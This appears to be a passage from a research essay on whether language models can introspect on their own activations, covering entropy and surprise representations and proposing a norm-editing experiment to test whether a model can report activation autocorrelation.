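Unlike a question about a model's current mood, a question about its earlier activations cannot change them. The autocorrelation of its activations over the first 2,000 tokens, for example, stays the same. But the model answers from a new state and has to retrieve information about the old one through attention. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models did this when giving ratings.

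The experimenter must also stop recording before the question begins. Suppose 2,000 tokens have norms that vary independently, so their autocorrelation is zero, and a 50-token question shifts the norms by 3.1 standard deviations. (Martorell and Bianchi measured probes, so the size of this shift is only an illustration.) Including the question would raise the autocorrelation to about 0.19, making the trajectory appear smoother just because someone had asked about it.

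### Entropy and surprise inside the model

Some scalars are better candidates for self-report than the autocorrelation of norms, because models already represent them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied output entropy and surprise. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability a model gives to token v at position t, and $x_t$ is the token that actually appears, these are

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v), \qquad s_t = -\ln p_t(x_t)$$

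A token the model gave a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, while one it gave 1% has a surprise of 4.6. When software draws tokens from the model's probabilities, surprise equals entropy on average. Text from another writer tends to be more surprising, so surprise could help a model recognize its own text.

Llama 3.1 70B behaves as if it recognizes its own text. Its median output entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Those texts differ in more than who wrote them, but the model's entropy was also lower on its own replies than on other models' replies to the same prompts. The version without chat training showed no such difference.

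Asvin G. and Lindsey then grouped activations at layer 21 by surprise, by entropy, and by running averages of past and future entropy. A running average of this kind updates at each token:

$$m_t = \lambda m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)H_t$$

where λ sets how quickly old values fade. For every quantity, the average activations of the groups formed an orderly curve, from which an observer could read the approximate value. The running average of past entropy is a summary statistic of a series, so this is the closest evidence that a model represents such a statistic about itself. It may not track the average separately, though. If entropy changes slowly, the current value already reveals much of the recent average.

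Steering activations along the entropy curve barely changed the output entropy, so the model may make little use of this representation. The representation of surprise did influence the output entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models could say when someone else had written the start of their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one behind the drop in entropy. A model can therefore respond to a property of its text without using the same mechanism to report it. The experimenters did not ask the model to give its entropy or surprise as a number.

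### A test that holds the text fixed

None of these studies asked a model for an autocorrelation or a spectrum. They asked about concepts, moods, average activations, and the location or strength of an injection, none of which depends on how the norms of successive tokens compare.

Since the text normally fixes the trajectory, a direct test has to change the activations. It could combine Ji-An's labelled examples with edits that preserve each vector's direction:

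1. Choose several hundred passages of about 200 tokens, and record the norms at an early layer.
2. For each passage, toss a coin. For heads, rearrange the norms among the tokens so that they rise and fall smoothly. For tails, put them in a jagged order.
3. Run the passage through the model with the rearranged norms, and stop editing before the score or any question.
4. Show the model 64 passages with a score of 1 for smooth and 0 for jagged, then have it score a new one.

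Both versions of a passage have the same words, mean norm, standard deviation and maximum. A coin flip determines the score, so the text can't be used to predict it, and a classifier trained on the text should be right half the time. With 400 new passages, an accuracy above about 55% would be unlikely by chance.

The experimenter should use many different smooth and jagged orders, or the model could learn that a long vector at one particular token means 1. The two versions should also change the norms by the same amount on average, so that a general detector of disturbances cannot separate them. A second experiment could use scores that depend on the spread of the norms instead of their order:

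| Score based on spread | Score based on order | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | The model has access to some effect of the order of norms |
| Above chance | At chance | It has access to the size of norms but not their order |
| At chance | At chance | It has no access, or could not learn the scores from examples |

A similar test would address Dadfar's correlation between "loop" words and autocorrelation. An experimenter could take a self-examination that Llama has already written, stop just before a "loop" word, and run the text twice, once with smooth norms at layer 5 and once with jagged ones. If autocorrelation influences word choice, "loop" should be more probable after the smooth version. Repetition could not explain the difference, because the preceding text would be identical. Checking the probabilities of unrelated words would show whether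 the edits had just made the model less certain.

Success would show that a model can read an imposed autocorrelation, but natural differences between runs may still be too small for it to read. Failure could mean that 64 examples were too few. Training the model on thousands of examples would reduce that problem, but a success might then come from a circuit that the training created.
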